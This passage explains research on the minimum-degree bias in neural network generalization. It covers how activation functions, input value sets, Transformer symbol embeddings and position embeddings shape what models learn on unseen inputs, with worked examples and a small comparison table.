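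The learned function depends heavily on the activation function. In experiments on this target with 15 coordinates, the weight on x₁ was 0.43 for ReLU, 0.37 for (1 + z)², 0.21 for softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) and 0.01 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function. With (1 + z)⁴, the model learned a quadratic function to represent a constant. The result also depends on the target. When the target was x₁x₂ and at least one of the two was always 1, the learned function stayed close to x₁ + x₂ − 1 for all four activations tested. With ReLU, the weight on the product was only 0.04.

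Pushkin and colleagues prove that low degree wins again under either of two conditions:

- The random first-layer weights shrink toward zero while the number of coordinates stays fixed. This works for any real inputs and any withheld region, if the activation is a polynomial with no missing powers. In the experiments it also worked for the sigmoid and softplus but not for ReLU, which is zero at zero. Subtracting 1 from ReLU fixed the problem.
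- The n possible values are the n-th roots of unity, which are complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle. For n = 2 these are +1 and −1. Distinct monomials again average to zero against each other, as they do on the Boolean cube.

Both theorems show only that the learned function has the lowest possible maximum degree, which is a weaker property than the full minimum-degree rule. In one experiment with small weights, where the target was x₂² + x₂ + 1 and x₁ was frozen, the model learned a function of the right degree that still used x₁.

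Transformers gave mixed results. With the constant target and five possible values, a Transformer ignored the frozen coordinate and learned the constant. With the target x₁x₂, values −1, 0 and 1, and at least one of the two coordinates always 1, it settled close to a polynomial of degree 4:

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)

This equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂ on these three values. The table compares it with the lowest-degree interpolator on the pairs absent from training.

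| Unseen pair | Target x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Smaller of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 and −1, in either order | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 and −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The mean squared error over the four unseen pairs is 6.25 for the lowest-degree interpolator and 1.5 for the minimum. Neither recovers multiplication, but the minimum stays within the range of the training outputs. Pushkin and colleagues ask whether the set of possible outputs affects what Transformers learn, and this case suggests that it might. However, on the Boolean version of the task, the encoder Transformer's output in the 2024 experiments came close to −3, so staying in range can't be a general rule. The training also differed, as Abbe and colleagues stopped once the loss was small, while Pushkin and colleagues continued until the weights settled. At the lower learning rate used in the Boolean experiments,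 the weights hadn't settled after six million steps.

Degree may also be the wrong measure here for a more basic reason. The Transformer converts each symbol into a learned vector and never receives the numbers −1, 0 and 1 as quantities, so swapping the names of two symbols would make no difference to it. When a coordinate has two values, a swap only flips its sign and leaves the degree of every function unchanged, but when it has three, swapping 0 and 1 turns a function of degree 1 into one of degree 2.

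### Low degree in a different basis

Architecture can also change which functions count as low-degree. Chen and colleagues give the example of a target 4x₁ + 3x₂ with x₂ frozen at +1, for which the ordinary rule selects 4x₁ + 3. If the model instead receives only the combination u = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, the only function of the form a + bu that fits the training data is the target, 5u. The published example also keeps a second combination, 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂. With both combinations, the rule does not select the target, because 4x₁ + 3 still fits and its squared weight at degree 1 is 16, compared with 25 for the target. Choosing u requires knowing the ratio of the two weights in advance, which is most of what the network was supposed to learn.

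Position embeddings can supply less specific knowledge. Chen and colleagues analyze a simplified attention model whose output is a weighted sum of the coordinates up to the last −1. If the model has a separate embedding for each absolute position, training on short inputs leaves the weights among later positions at zero, and the model fails on any target that depends on them. If the weight depends only on the distance between two positions, short inputs also train the weights that longer inputs use. The model then generalizes to longer inputs exactly when the target gives no weight to distances absent from training.

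In real inputs, the length of a string may not match the size of the problem. When numbers are not padded, 1 + 1234 is a shorter string than 123 + 123 but contains a longer number. Chen and colleagues therefore designed an embedding that compares distances to markers such as the plus and equals signs. A Transformer with this embedding learned four-digit addition and added five-digit numbers almost perfectly after 200,000 training steps, whereas one with ordinary relative positions failed on the longer numbers.
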